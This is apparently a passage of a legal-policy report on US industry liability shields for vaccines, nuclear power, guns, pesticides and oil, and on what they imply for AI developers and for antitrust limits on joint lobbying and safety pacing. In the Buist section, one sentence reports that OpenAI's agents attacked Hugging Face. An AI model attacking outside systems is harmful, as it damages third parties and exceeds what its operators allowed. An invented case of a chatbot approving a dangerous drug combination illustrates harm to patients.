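A claimant who rejects the result can still sue the maker, but not over unavoidable side effects. In *Bruesewitz* the Supreme Court held 6–2 that this limit bars every claim that a different design would have been safer. Justice Sonia Sotomayor objected that the ruling left nobody to make sure manufacturers kept up with scientific advances.

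The bargain has become worse for claimants over time. Congress has never raised the $250,000 cap, which would be about $750,000 today if it had risen with inflation. The act also allows only eight specialist judges, so claims can take years. By 2025 the programme had paid roughly $5 billion to about 12,000 people, many of them through settlements that did not determine whether a vaccine had caused the injury. Health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a long-standing critic of the makers' protection, announced in July 2025 that he would overhaul the programme. He can add injuries to the list by regulation, but only Congress can repeal the immunity, and it seems not to have done so.

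Covid-19 vaccines are covered by a different law, the PREP Act of 2005, which bars almost all lawsuits except those over wilful misconduct. Injured people have one year to apply to a separate fund, which has no judges and doesn't pay their lawyers. By late 2025 that fund had paid a few dozen of more than 13,000 covid claims. The 1986 act also replaced lawsuits with a fund, but it gave claimants a realistic chance of being paid.

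### Nuclear power

The nuclear industry won legal protection before it had a serious accident or faced a wave of lawsuits. In the 1950s, reactor makers and electricity companies told Congress they would stay out of nuclear power unless lawmakers limited their liability. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped total liability at $560 million per accident, of which private insurers would pay $60 million and the government the rest.

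In 1975 Congress began to replace the government's share with a charge on the industry. Each nuclear site now carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country has to contribute up to about $158 million for each reactor it runs, at no more than about $25 million a year. The insurance and the contributions for around 95 reactors, including a small surcharge, come to just over $16 billion.

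Suppose an accident does $3 billion of damage. The operator's insurance pays the first $500 million. The other $2.5 billion comes to about $26 million per reactor, so a company with ten reactors pays about $260 million over two years for an accident at a rival's plant.

The act also simplifies claims. The same insurance covers the operator's suppliers, so victims don't have to work out whether the electricity company or a valve maker was to blame. If regulators classify an accident as extraordinary, the companies lose several defences, including the argument that a victim was partly at fault. Regulators decided that the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania didn't qualify. Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs after it, and no accident since has reached the second layer.

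The main criticism of Price-Anderson is that its $16 billion limit on liability might be far too low. The Fukushima disaster in Japan has cost well over $100 billion, including the clean-up. If damage exceeds the limit, the act commits Congress only to consider what further compensation to provide, so the industry gets free protection against the cost of its worst accidents. Victims of smaller accidents are probably better off than under ordinary law, since a company with a single plant could go bankrupt and leave them with nothing.

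Nuclear operators that pay for each other's accidents also have a reason to monitor each other's safety. After Three Mile Island, they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects and grades members' plants. The shared charge doesn't fully explain this, because every operator also feared that a second accident would end public support for nuclear power. In 2024 Congress extended the Price-Anderson Act to the end of 2065.

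### Firearms

New Orleans sued the gun industry in October 1998, and Chicago followed two weeks later. More than thirty cities and counties eventually sued, helped by some of the lawyers who had fought the tobacco companies. New Orleans argued that guns lacked safety devices that would stop children and thieves from firing them. Chicago argued that the companies oversupplied suburban shops, knowing that many of the guns would end up illegally in the city.

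In March 2000 Smith & Wesson, then one of the largest handgun makers, broke with the rest of the industry by promising the Clinton administration that it would fit its guns with locks, develop a gun that only its owner could fire, and sell only through dealers who accepted a code of conduct. In return the government dropped its threat to sue, and some cities agreed to drop Smith & Wesson from their cases.

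The National Rifle Association (NRA), which represents gun owners, denounced the deal, and many customers and dealers stopped buying from the company. Dealers particularly disliked the code because it applied to every brand they sold. Tomkins, the British owner of Smith & Wesson, had bought the company for about $112 million in 1987. In 2001 Tomkins sold it for $15 million to a buyer that also took on its debts. The next administration never enforced the agreement.

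Customers punished Smith & Wesson for breaking with the rest of its industry, at no cost to its rivals. Liggett, the small cigarette maker that settled with the states, suffered nothing comparable because smokers didn't care which company had settled. Customers would also be less likely to punish an AI developer that broke with its industry, since few people choose a chatbot for its maker's views on lawsuits.

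The NRA and the gun industry's trade association, the National Shooting Sports Foundation, persuaded more than thirty states to restrict lawsuits against the industry. Their first federal bill failed in March 2004. Senators who favoured gun control had added amendments that the NRA couldn't accept, so it told its allies to vote the bill down. A new version, the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act, passed the Senate by 65 votes to 31 and the House by 283 to 144. President George W. Bush signed it on 26 October 2005.

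The act bars suits against gun makers, dealers and their trade associations over harm that someone else caused by misusing a gun unlawfully. It also ended cases that were already in court. It has six exceptions, of which these matter most to victims:

- A dealer can be liable for handing a gun to someone it should have known was dangerous.
- A maker or dealer can be liable if it knowingly broke a law on the sale or marketing of guns and so caused the harm.
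- A maker can be liable for a defect, but not if the person who fired the gun was committing a crime.

An owner can sue the manufacturer if a pistol goes off when dropped, but if a thief steals the pistol and shoots someone, the law treats the thief's crime as the only cause, even if a better lock would have stopped him.

In exchange, Congress required dealers to supply a lock or other safety device with each handgun they sell, though many makers were already supplying them. Congress did not set up a fund for victims. Green (2026) writes in *Congress Once Shielded Gun Makers. Now It’s Fossil Fuel Companies’ Turn* that no negligence case against a gun maker has gone to trial since.

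Some claims have still succeeded through the exceptions. In 2015 a Milwaukee jury ordered a gun shop to pay nearly $6 million to two police officers for selling a pistol to a man who was buying it for a teenager. In 2022 insurers for Remington, by then bankrupt, paid $73 million to families of people murdered at Sandy Hook school. Connecticut's highest court had ruled that the company might have broken a state law on marketing. New York and several other states have since passed laws meant to fit the same exception, and a federal appeals court upheld New York's in July 2025.

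Mexico also relied on this exception when it sued seven American gun makers and a distributor in 2021, claiming that they had helped dealers sell guns illegally to traffickers. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the suit in June 2025 in *Smith & Wesson Brands v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos*. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that Mexico hadn't plausibly alleged that the makers aided the illegal sales, because knowing that some dealers break the law and doing little about it doesn't amount to aiding them.

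### Pesticides

Bayer, the German chemical and drug company, inherited the lawsuits over the weedkiller Roundup when it bought Monsanto in 2018. About 200,000 people have claimed that Roundup's active ingredient, glyphosate, gave them cancer. Only a couple of dozen cases have reached juries, according to WFTV's *Court approves $7.25 billion settlement with Bayer*, but one jury in Georgia awarded $2.1 billion. The World Health Organization's cancer agency calls glyphosate probably carcinogenic. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) says it isn't likely to cause cancer when people follow the instructions.

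Most claimants argued that Monsanto should have put a cancer warning on the label. Bayer therefore sought a rule that an EPA-approved label is sufficient warning, and pursued it in state legislatures, Congress and the Supreme Court at the same time.

Bayer was backing about a dozen state bills by March 2026, according to Reuters' *Bayer takes its battle on pesticide liability to Kansas* (2026). North Dakota and Georgia had already passed their bills. The Modern Ag Alliance, which Bayer helped to found, did much of the public campaigning. After the Kansas House passed a label bill by 81 votes to 36, the Modern Ag Alliance (2026) thanked lawmakers on behalf of farmers and described itself as a coalition of more than 110 agricultural organisations, without mentioning Bayer. In Missouri, the head of the state's soybean association testified for a similar bill, which a Senate committee approved,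 according to KBIA's *Senate committee approves limits on state pesticide warning labels* (2026).

Other pesticide makers faced far less liability than Bayer, so the company found allies among its customers. Farmers had reason to join because Bayer had warned that the lawsuits might force it to stop making glyphosate. They and their workers are also among the people most exposed to it. A hospital that relied on a frontier developer's model might lobby for that developer for the same reason, even though the model could harm its own patients.

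Congress was less willing. The House farm bill originally contained a section that would have blocked suits over missing warnings when a pesticide's label complied with EPA rules. Activists from the Make America Healthy Again movement, many of whom had supported Donald Trump, campaigned against it. On 30 April the House voted 280 to 142 to remove the section. Seventy-three Republicans voted for removal, according to Fox News' *House Republicans splinter over pesticide provision in farm bill*, as did all but six Democrats, according to Kelleher's *In a MAHA win, House passes Farm Bill*. Representative Austin Scott of Georgia, who wanted to keep the section, told colleagues that it gave "no liability shield for the pesticide in the jug". The section did concern only the label, but most of the lawsuits were based on the label.

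Eight weeks later the Supreme Court gave Bayer most of what the House had refused. John Durnell had used Roundup for about twenty years and developed non-Hodgkin lymphoma, and a Missouri jury had awarded him $1.25 million. On 25 June the Court overturned the award by 7 votes to 2 in *Monsanto v. Durnell*. The federal pesticide law forbids states to impose labelling requirements "in addition to or different from" federal ones. Hjelmaas, in *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings*, sets out the majority's reasoning:

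1. A jury that makes a company pay for leaving out a warning is in effect imposing a labelling requirement.
2. Companies must use the label that the EPA approved and can't change it without permission, so the approved label is itself the federal requirement.
3. The EPA approved Roundup's label without a cancer warning, so a state that demands one is adding to federal law.

Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, disagreed with the second step. She thought the real federal requirement was the law's general ban on misleading labels, which Missouri's rule merely repeated. The law also says that registering a pesticide is no defence to breaking that ban. WBJB's *Supreme Court backs Monsanto in its fight against liability* (2026) reports that Jackson wrote that the ruling left Durnell "without a remedy". In its judgment, the Supreme Court (2026) sent the case back to Missouri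 and ordered Durnell to pay Monsanto $8,113.15 in costs.

Business groups also supported Monsanto in court. The US Chamber of Commerce, the American Chemistry Council and the drug makers' association PhRMA joined two other groups in an amicus brief, according to Legal Newsline's *Justices side with Monsanto in Roundup labeling case*. Like Monsanto, drug makers sell products under labels that a federal agency approves, and they would like courts to treat that approval as a defence.

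In exchange for this shield, the public gets a required agency review of each pesticide before anyone sells it and again every fifteen years. The quality of that review depends on the agency's evidence. Iowa Public Radio's *A judge approves Bayer's $7 billion nationwide Roundup settlement* (2026) reports that a journal retracted a widely cited study supporting glyphosate's safety because of concerns about its authors' independence. The EPA is reviewing glyphosate again. The *Durnell* ruling may not help a company if the EPA never looked at the risk in question, since National Law Review's *SCOTUS* reads it as applying "at least where EPA has affirmatively evaluated the risk". The Kansas bill, as the Modern Ag Alliance described it, had no such limit, so similar bills could still matter after the ruling.

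Victims will also receive money, though not because of the shield. In February, before the Supreme Court heard the case, Bayer offered up to $7.25 billion over about two decades to settle current and future claims. A Missouri judge approved the settlement on 20 November. Average payments range from $10,000 for people who fell ill at 78 or older to $165,000 for heavily exposed workers who developed an aggressive cancer before 60. The lawyers will receive $600 million. Bayer and the claimants each gave up the chance of a complete victory, and after June it was clear that the claimants had needed the deal more. They can still sue over Roundup's design, but in October a Missouri jury sided with Bayer on claims of design defects, negligence and fraud.

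The fight in Congress wasn't over by the end of the year. The Senate's farm bill left out pesticide labelling (Picon and Yachnin, *Senate farm bill leaves out contentious policies. Democrats are not impressed*, 2026). In August the bill failed to win a majority in committee, mainly because of changes to nutrition programmes (Heller, *Senate farm bill stumbles in committee*, 2026). Republicans also voted down an amendment protecting people's right to sue pesticide makers (SEJ, *Senate Republicans Vote Down Farm Bill Amendment On Pesticide Liability*, 2026). In November more than 170 groups were still asking Democratic leaders to remove provisions that they said would weaken pesticide safety (SEJ, *Groups Urge Dems To Remove Farm Bill Items That Weaken Pesticide Safety*, 2026).

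### Oil

More than 70 state and local governments have sued oil companies, mostly for allegedly deceiving the public about climate change. New York and Vermont have also passed "climate superfund" laws, which charge large producers for damage from past emissions.

The oil industry has openly asked for protection from climate lawsuits. In 2025 the American Petroleum Institute (API), its main trade association, and the oil company ConocoPhillips lobbied Congress on draft legislation to limit climate liability. The same year, 16 Republican state attorneys general proposed a liability shield modelled on the 2005 gun law, according to *Federal Bill Would Put Big Oil Above the Law*, a release from the Center for Climate Integrity, which supports the lawsuits. In January 2026 API said blocking what it called "abusive" climate suits was a top priority.

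Representative Harriet Hageman and Senator Ted Cruz introduced the Stop Climate Shakedowns Act in April. It would dismiss pending climate suits, void the superfund laws and block similar future efforts. Mother Jones' *GOP Lawmakers Are Pushing “Alarming” Bills to Shield Big Oil* (2026) reported that API and the refiners' association thanked the sponsors in a joint statement. Utah and Tennessee have passed their own shield laws, and legislators in Iowa, Louisiana and Oklahoma have introduced bills, according to Common Dreams' *Climate Defenders Warn GOP Immunity Bill Puts 'Big Oil Above the Law'* (2026). Green cites a ProPublica investigation that traced much of the drafting of the state bills to groups linked to the conservative legal activist Leonard Leo, so API may not be the main organiser outside Washington.

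The comparison with guns makes the oil bill look more justified than it is. The gun law mostly protects companies from liability for other people's crimes, and they remain liable for knowingly breaking marketing laws, whereas the climate suits accuse the oil companies themselves of deception. Nothing in the published accounts of the bill suggests that the industry would pay into a fund or accept new duties in return for protection.

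The companies' best argument is that one state can't use its own law to charge for emissions from all over the world. Suncor and ExxonMobil made this argument to the US Supreme Court in a case that began in 2018, when Boulder, Colorado, sued them for the local costs of climate change. The Colorado Supreme Court had let the case go forward in May 2025. The Trump administration supported the companies in a brief that the Court hadn't asked for, which Mondaq's *Climate Change and State Authority* calls very unusual. Some state judges also agree. Maryland's highest court dismissed three similar suits in 2026, and one of its judges wrote that local governments were trying to use state law "to regulate global conduct", as National Law Review's *Suncor v. Boulder Brings Future of State Climate Litigation Before Supreme Court* (2026) reports.

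Boulder replies that it wants compensation for harm in Colorado that deceptive marketing helped to cause, and that it isn't trying to control emissions anywhere. According to National Law Review's *Suncor v. Boulder County*, much depends on which description the justices accept, because their earlier rulings limit what a state can do about pollution from outside its borders. Boulder's description fits a claim over false advertising well, but it is harder to accept if the damages would cover harm from every barrel sold.

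The oil companies also argue that only the federal government can regulate greenhouse gases, but the EPA has withdrawn the finding on which it based its limits on vehicle emissions. The pesticide companies, by contrast, could cite an agency that had examined the risk and approved the label. If the oil companies win, the states may be unable to regulate greenhouse gases, and the EPA may be unable to regulate those from vehicles.

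The justices heard the case on 5 October. KSUT's *SCOTUS hears arguments on whether Colorado or federal court should hear Boulder* (2026) reports that several doubted they should decide it before the Colorado courts had finished. Justice Samuel Alito withdrew from the case, and if the other eight split evenly, Boulder's win in Colorado would stand. KSUT doesn't expect a decision before spring 2027. *The Hidden Tax On Your Energy Bill That No One Voted For*, an opinion piece by Isaac that sides with the companies, says about 60 similar suits are in effect waiting for the decision.

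Two federal courts have struck down New York's superfund law, according to *How 3 Pending Cases May Reshape State GHG Liability Rules* (Andrée, Christensen and Paul, 2026). The House Judiciary Committee scheduled the oil bill for 16 September (Center for Climate Integrity, *Big Oil Immunity Bill Will Be Considered in House Committee Wednesday*), but Congress doesn't seem to have passed it. Bills that haven't become law lapse on 3 January 2027, when Democratic majorities take over in both chambers, so the industry's best hope is now the Supreme Court.

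### Where AI shields fit

The conditional liability shields proposed for AI developers so far, Illinois's SB 3444 and Senator Lummis's RISE Act, require little more than a published safety plan or model card, which the developer writes itself. The pesticide law is stricter, because an agency reviews the company's evidence and approves the label's wording. Neither AI bill would compensate victims.

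An AI scheme on the vaccine model would suit Ruth Alder, the invented patient who bled after a chatbot approved ibuprofen. If her drug combination were on an official list, she could claim her $400,000 in medical bills and up to $250,000 for pain and suffering, without proving carelessness or finding out which company had left the filter off. She would receive at most $650,000, which is less than the $800,000 she would collect after winning in court but more than the $500,000 she might be left with if her home-care agency went bankrupt. The vaccine list works because vaccines cause a small number of known injuries, but a chatbot can harm people in too many ways to list. An AI scheme would probably have to start with a few well-understood mistakes.

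The nuclear model fits catastrophes better. To match the nuclear industry's $16 billion, five frontier developers would each have to promise more than $3 billion, which Google could afford far more easily than a new entrant. Dividing the cost would also be harder than it is for the nuclear industry, which can count reactors. Developers could split it in proportion to revenue, users or computing power, and each would favour the measure that gave it the smallest share. Asbestos companies disagreed over this kind of formula.

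Vaccine makers and nuclear companies could also make a threat that legislators believed. Two of the three manufacturers of a childhood vaccine had already stopped making it, and electricity companies could choose not to build reactors. Trade associations have warned that AI companies might leave strict states, but frontier developers seem unlikely to abandon the American market while they are competing so hard for it. A developer of open models might more plausibly stop releasing them. Without a believable threat, the industry would probably have to offer more than paperwork to persuade a sceptical legislature to protect it from lawsuits.

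AI developers could also win protection the way Bayer did, through a federal approval system and a clause barring different state requirements. Hjelmaas expects other regulated industries to cite *Durnell* wherever a federal law has similar wording. If Congress told an agency to approve chatbots' safety warnings and added such a clause, Ruth could probably no longer argue that the assistant should have warned her about ibuprofen. She might still be able to sue over the missing filter, since that is a matter of design. Few voters would notice that this safety law also protected companies from lawsuits.

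| Shield | Who organised | What triggered the campaign | What the industry conceded | Are victims paid? | Position at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccines (1986) | Makers and paediatricians, with parents seeking compensation | Lawsuits that drove two of three makers out | A tax on each dose | Yes, without proof of fault, but with a 1986 cap | In force; the health secretary wants changes |
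| Nuclear power (1957) | Reactor makers and electricity companies | Fear of an uninsurable accident | Shared payments by all operators, and fewer defences | Yes, up to about $16 billion | In force until the end of 2065 |
| Firearms (2005) | The NRA and the National Shooting Sports Foundation | City lawsuits from 1998 | Locks or safety devices with handguns | Only through the exceptions | In force; several states have passed laws to use an exception |
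| Pesticides (*Durnell* and state laws) | Bayer, with farm groups | About 200,000 Roundup claims | Nothing new; the EPA already approved labels | Only through Bayer's settlement | Won in the Supreme Court; the House rejected a shield |
| Oil (proposed) | API, the refiners' association and Republican attorneys general | Suits by more than 70 governments, and superfund laws | Nothing so far | No | Federal bill apparently not passed; *Suncor* undecided |
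| AI (SB 3444 and the RISE Act) | OpenAI backed SB 3444, then disowned its shield; Senator Lummis proposed the RISE Act | Mostly fear of future claims | Published safety documents | No | SB 3444 failed in committee; Congress hasn't passed the RISE Act |

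## When does joint opposition become illegal?

Competing gun makers lobbied together for their liability shield, and competing oil companies are now lobbying together for one. Antitrust law generally allows joint lobbying, but Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, still applies to many things companies might do alongside it. Section 1 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a company that violates it can owe three times the damage it caused.

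### Asking the government together

Petitioning immunity comes from two Supreme Court cases. The first arose in the early 1950s, when a group of eastern railroads hired a public relations firm to turn the public against long-distance trucking. The firm circulated material that seemed to come from independent civic groups, and helped persuade Pennsylvania's governor to veto a bill allowing heavier trucks. The truckers sued, and in *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961) the Court ruled unanimously for the railroads. It reasoned that the Sherman Act regulates business rather than politics, and that officials need to hear what people want. The campaign did not violate antitrust law, even though the railroads had misled the public and wanted to hurt their competitors.

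In *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965), a small coal company accused the miners' union and the largest mining companies of trying to drive small mines out of business, partly by lobbying the labor secretary for a high minimum wage at companies selling coal to a federal power agency. The Court held that such lobbying is lawful even if its purpose is to eliminate competition. But it did not extend that protection to the union's alleged promise to the large companies that it would demand the same high wages from the small ones. So large AI developers could lawfully lobby Congress to require audits that only they can afford, but they couldn't lawfully agree among themselves to make audits a condition of doing business with a start-up.

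Immunity doesn't cover sham petitions, which are meant to hurt a rival through the process itself, whatever the outcome. In *Professional Real Estate Investors v. Columbia Pictures* (1993), eight film studios had sued a hotel for copyright infringement because it rented videodiscs to guests. They lost, and the hotel argued that the suit had been a sham. The Court held that a lawsuit can be a sham only if no reasonable litigant could realistically expect to win it. Judges consider the claimant's motives only if the suit is that weak. The studios had a respectable legal argument, so they were immune. Trade associations that challenge state AI laws would nearly always be immune too.

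### Where the protection ends

Companies lose much of this protection when they act through a private body. A private fire-safety association writes the National Electrical Code, which many states adopt as law. In 1980 makers of steel conduit feared that the next edition would approve a plastic competitor. Steel interests recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the plastic, which the association rejected by 394 votes to 390. The steel makers argued that this was lobbying, because governments would adopt the code. In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988) the Court disagreed, since the association had no official authority and many of its voters had money at stake.

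Companies also can't restrain trade themselves to pressure a government. In 1983 about a hundred lawyers who regularly defended poor people in Washington, DC, agreed to stop taking new cases until the city raised their fees. The city gave in within two weeks. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990) the Court held that the boycott was illegal price-fixing, even though the lawyers wanted legislation and their fees were low. Unlike the railroads, which had asked the government to restrain trade, the lawyers had restrained it themselves.

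CCIA's warning that some chatbot providers might leave Maryland was a prediction, and immunity covers it. If five developers agreed to withdraw from a state the day its governor signed a bill, they would be organizing a boycott, as the Washington lawyers did.

### How courts infer an agreement

Few companies write down an illegal agreement, so courts often have to infer one from behaviour. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), customers claimed that regional phone companies had agreed to stay out of one another's territories. They relied mainly on the fact that the companies had stayed out, but also cited one chief executive's remark that entering might bring in quick money but wouldn't be right. The Supreme Court dismissed the case 7–2 because each company had good reasons of its own to stay in its territory. It held that a complaint must contain facts that make an agreement plausible. This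 is hard on claimants, who must meet the test before discovery gives them the companies' emails.

Judges call the additional facts "plus factors". The usual ones are a motive to conspire, conduct that would hurt a company unless its rivals did the same, and signs that the companies communicated. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a Texas cinema chain sent eight film distributors the same letter, which named all eight as recipients and asked them to impose restrictions on cheaper cinemas. Each distributor knew the others had the letter and knew it would lose business if it complied alone. They largely complied, and the Court inferred an agreement.

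By this standard, refusing to settle is weak evidence of an agreement. A developer may spend more on fighting a claim than the claim is worth to discourage other claimants, as the cigarette makers did. The refusal would be more suspicious if the claim concerned a one-off fault in a retired model, and if all five developers had started refusing such claims in the month after their chief lawyers met.

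Rivals can also coordinate through a supplier. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court revived claims over shared pricing software and emphasised allegations about non-public data and common price recommendations. Developers would run a similar risk if they gave confidential settlement figures to the same claims service and it told each of them what to offer.

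### Seven things AI developers might do together

The table assumes that the developers have agreed on each act.

| Act | Position under US antitrust law |
|---|---|
| Signing a letter against a bill | Protected |
| Filing a shared amicus brief | Protected |
| Sharing defence lawyers in a case they all face | Lawful |
| Promising never to settle | Unsettled |
| Using identical terms that make customers liable | Not protected, and probably illegal |
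| Refusing to buy insurance | Not protected, and probably illegal |
| Punishing a company that defects | Depends on the punishment |

The letter and the brief are ordinary petitioning, because in 1972 the Court extended immunity to requests made to judges. Sharing lawyers is also safe as long as the lawyers don't pass one client's prices or product plans to another.

The promise never to settle is much harder to classify. In the videodisc case, a federal appeals court in California treated the decision to accept or reject a settlement as part of the lawsuit, which favours immunity. But the studios were parties to that suit. Developers who promise not to settle claims that nobody has filed yet, including claims against only one of them, aren't asking a court for anything.

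The developers might still win an antitrust case, because the Sherman Act protects competition and it isn't clear that companies compete over how they treat claimants. Ruth Alder can't take her claim to whichever developer offers the best settlement. She would have a stronger case if one developer had advertised that it compensated injured users promptly and the others had persuaded it to stop. The developers' promise to each other would also cause problems under lawyers' professional rules, which leave the decision to settle to each client.

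Agreements on contract terms are easier to judge. In *Catalano v. Target Sales* (1980), beer wholesalers had agreed to stop giving shops short-term credit, and the Supreme Court treated this as price-fixing because credit is part of the price. Responsibility for an AI's mistakes is part of the price too. Suppose Ruth's home-care agency pays $5,000 a month for a model, and the developer's promise to cover injury claims is worth $1,000 of that. If all the developers agreed to drop the promise and keep their prices, the agency would in effect pay $1,000 a month more. A trade association can usually publish a template contract if members are free to ignore it.

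Developers might jointly refuse to buy insurance to force premiums down, to avoid safety audits that insurers demand, or to make a compulsory-insurance bill look unworkable. The Washington lawyers' case suggests that a political aim wouldn't make the refusal legal. A joint insurance pool would be more likely to be legal, because it could offer cover that no member can buy alone, and a court would weigh that benefit against any harm to competition.

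Members of an association can criticise or outvote a company that backs a strict liability bill, and they can usually expel it. Expulsion becomes legally risky if the association controls something the company needs to compete. If two developers that also rent out data centres agreed to cut off a third developer because it had supported the bill, a court would probably treat the agreement as an illegal boycott. Either company acting alone could usually drop the customer.

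### Fraud and secrecy

Petitioning immunity doesn't excuse perjury before Congress, and in the tobacco case it didn't protect deliberate fraud. Federal law makes it a crime to use phones or the internet in a scheme to get money or property by deceit. The racketeering statute adds penalties for running an organisation or informal group through a pattern of such crimes.

Suppose five developers jointly test their chatbots and find that 3% of answers approve dangerous drug combinations. If their association tells hospitals that the tests found no such errors, the association and its members may be committing fraud. Warning senators that strict liability will drive engineers abroad is a prediction, and a wrong prediction isn't fraud. Under the racketeering statute, private claimants can recover three times their business or property losses, but nothing for bodily injury itself. A hospital that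 bought the chatbot could therefore use the statute more easily than Ruth could.

Ruth's lawyers would also have to obtain the documents. A client that shows its lawyer's advice to an outsider normally loses the right to keep it secret. Common-interest privilege makes an exception for parties with a shared legal interest, so co-defendants can exchange drafts and assessments of witnesses. The exception would usually cover a memo about defending Ruth's case, but probably not one about which senators to call, even if a lawyer wrote it. Courts differ on how far the privilege extends, and New York's highest court limits it to pending or reasonably expected lawsuits.

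Under the crime-fraud exception, a client loses the privilege if it used the lawyer's help to commit a crime or fraud. The other side must produce some evidence of this before a judge will read the papers in private and decide. In 1998 a Minnesota judge relied on the exception to release thousands of tobacco documents. The exception works less well when it is unclear whether the conduct was illegal. For example, a confidential defence agreement might contain a promise never to settle, and claimants could struggle to show that the promise was criminal or fraudulent without first seeing the agreement.

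### Europe

EU competition law applies directly to the decisions of trade associations, so an association's recommendation to its members can be illegal in itself. The law also bans "concerted practices", in which rivals knowingly cooperate without reaching a full agreement, and one meeting can be enough to establish one. Parallel behaviour alone is weak evidence of coordination. The EU's Court of Justice held in 1993 that similar wood-pulp prices proved coordination only if nothing else could plausibly explain them.

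Europe has no doctrine as developed as petitioning immunity, but its regulators have rarely treated joint lobbying as a violation. The twelve associations that opposed the AI Liability Directive seem to have faced no competition case for doing so. Official encouragement is a weak defence, however, when competitors agree on business conduct. In 2003 the European Commission fined French farmers' and slaughterhouses' federations for setting minimum beef prices, although the agriculture minister had urged them to make a deal.

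### The dispute over an antitrust waiver

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, raised the related question of whether rivals may agree to build AI more slowly. His essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" proposed three steps. The first, placing independent evaluators inside each company, doesn't require rivals to coordinate, according to the law firm Holland & Knight. In the second, developers in democratic countries would coordinate on limits, for example that a model able to exploit software flaws by itself must pass certain safety tests before anyone develops it further. They might also limit computing power or the use of AI to improve AI. The third step would extend coordination to other governments. Amodei wrote that the US government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

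Three days later, Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson, speaking for himself, said that companies seeking both regulation and an exemption were asking for "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge", according to The Indian Express. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, was more welcoming. He said that any frontier lab with a concern "would get a meeting", and his department was considering new guidance, according to Mondaq.

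Their predecessors also saw no need for an exemption. Lina Khan, a former chair of the commission, thought existing laws could deal with dangerous products. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the antitrust division, said the law already allows legitimate work on safety and security. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who responded opposed an exemption but wanted guidance. One recalled a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

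Smaller developers had a commercial reason to object. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of Cohere, wrote that "a small group of commercially aligned companies" shouldn't write the rules behind a waiver. Hanley and Rao's *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026) calls the request "a ruse" in its subtitle. OpenAI also disagreed with Anthropic. Its policy chief, Chris Lehane, said OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and didn't need a waiver to talk. Evan Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* also argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

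They were partly arguing about different activities. In 2014 the two agencies said that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to break antitrust law, and a warning about a new way to bypass a chatbot's safeguards is similar to that kind of information. An agreement on when to release models is much closer to a cartel's limit on output. If competitors agree only to limit output, courts condemn the agreement without examining its effects (the per se rule). Courts weigh a restriction's benefits to competition against its harms when it is part of a legitimate joint project (the rule of reason).

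A safety motive may not make joint action legal. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids led to unsafe buildings. The Court refused to consider whether competition itself was dangerous. One of the Chamber's experts thinks this case may stop courts from weighing safety against competition at all.

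The best argument for a waiver is that agency guidance doesn't bind judges or private claimants. Agencies can promise not to sue, and courts may find their reasoning persuasive, but customers can still bring a case. This argument is weak for threat-sharing, which already has a good defence, and stronger for an agreement on the pace of development, though such an agreement also poses the greatest danger to competition. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes the companies' request to Congress and regulators as a broad exemption covering a coordinated slowdown, so the request may not have been "narrow" in practice.

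### Buist v. Anthropic

Four consumers sued six days after the essay. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that they filed a class action in federal court in California against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (the current name of xAI), seeking triple damages and an order stopping the alleged agreement. They pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and say that slower progress will make their subscriptions less valuable, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026).

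The evidence in the complaint is all public. Amodei published his essay on 12 September, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed agreement the same day. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI wouldn't wait for an exemption, and Lehane then confirmed the talks with Anthropic and Google. The complaint calls the agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". It cites Amodei's request for a waiver as a sign that the companies knew the legal risk.

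The claimants don't allege that the safety concerns are fake. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they say they don't object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. That helps them avoid petitioning immunity, since they are attacking the alleged private deal. The companies can't be liable for requesting a waiver, because the request is petitioning. But under *Pennington*, a judge may admit evidence of lobbying if it helps show the purpose of other conduct.

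The claimants' weakest point is proving an agreement. A company can say that the industry should slow down without promising a rival that it will, and the public statements set no date or limit. OpenAI also had its own reason to be cautious, having already paused some training in August after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The reported talks are better evidence, but they may have covered only information-sharing that the law allows. If the claimants prove an agreement to slow development, the law looks much more favourable to them. They argue that rivals can't decide for themselves that competition is "too dangerous" (CBS News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*), which closely follows the engineers' case.

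SpaceXAI tried to use an arbitration clause to leave the case, and the claimants opposed the attempt in October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). The judge refused to separate the company from the other defendants (Mathur-Ashton, 16 November 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). The court doesn't seem to have decided yet whether the complaint describes a plausible agreement.

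### Could safety talks become liability talks?

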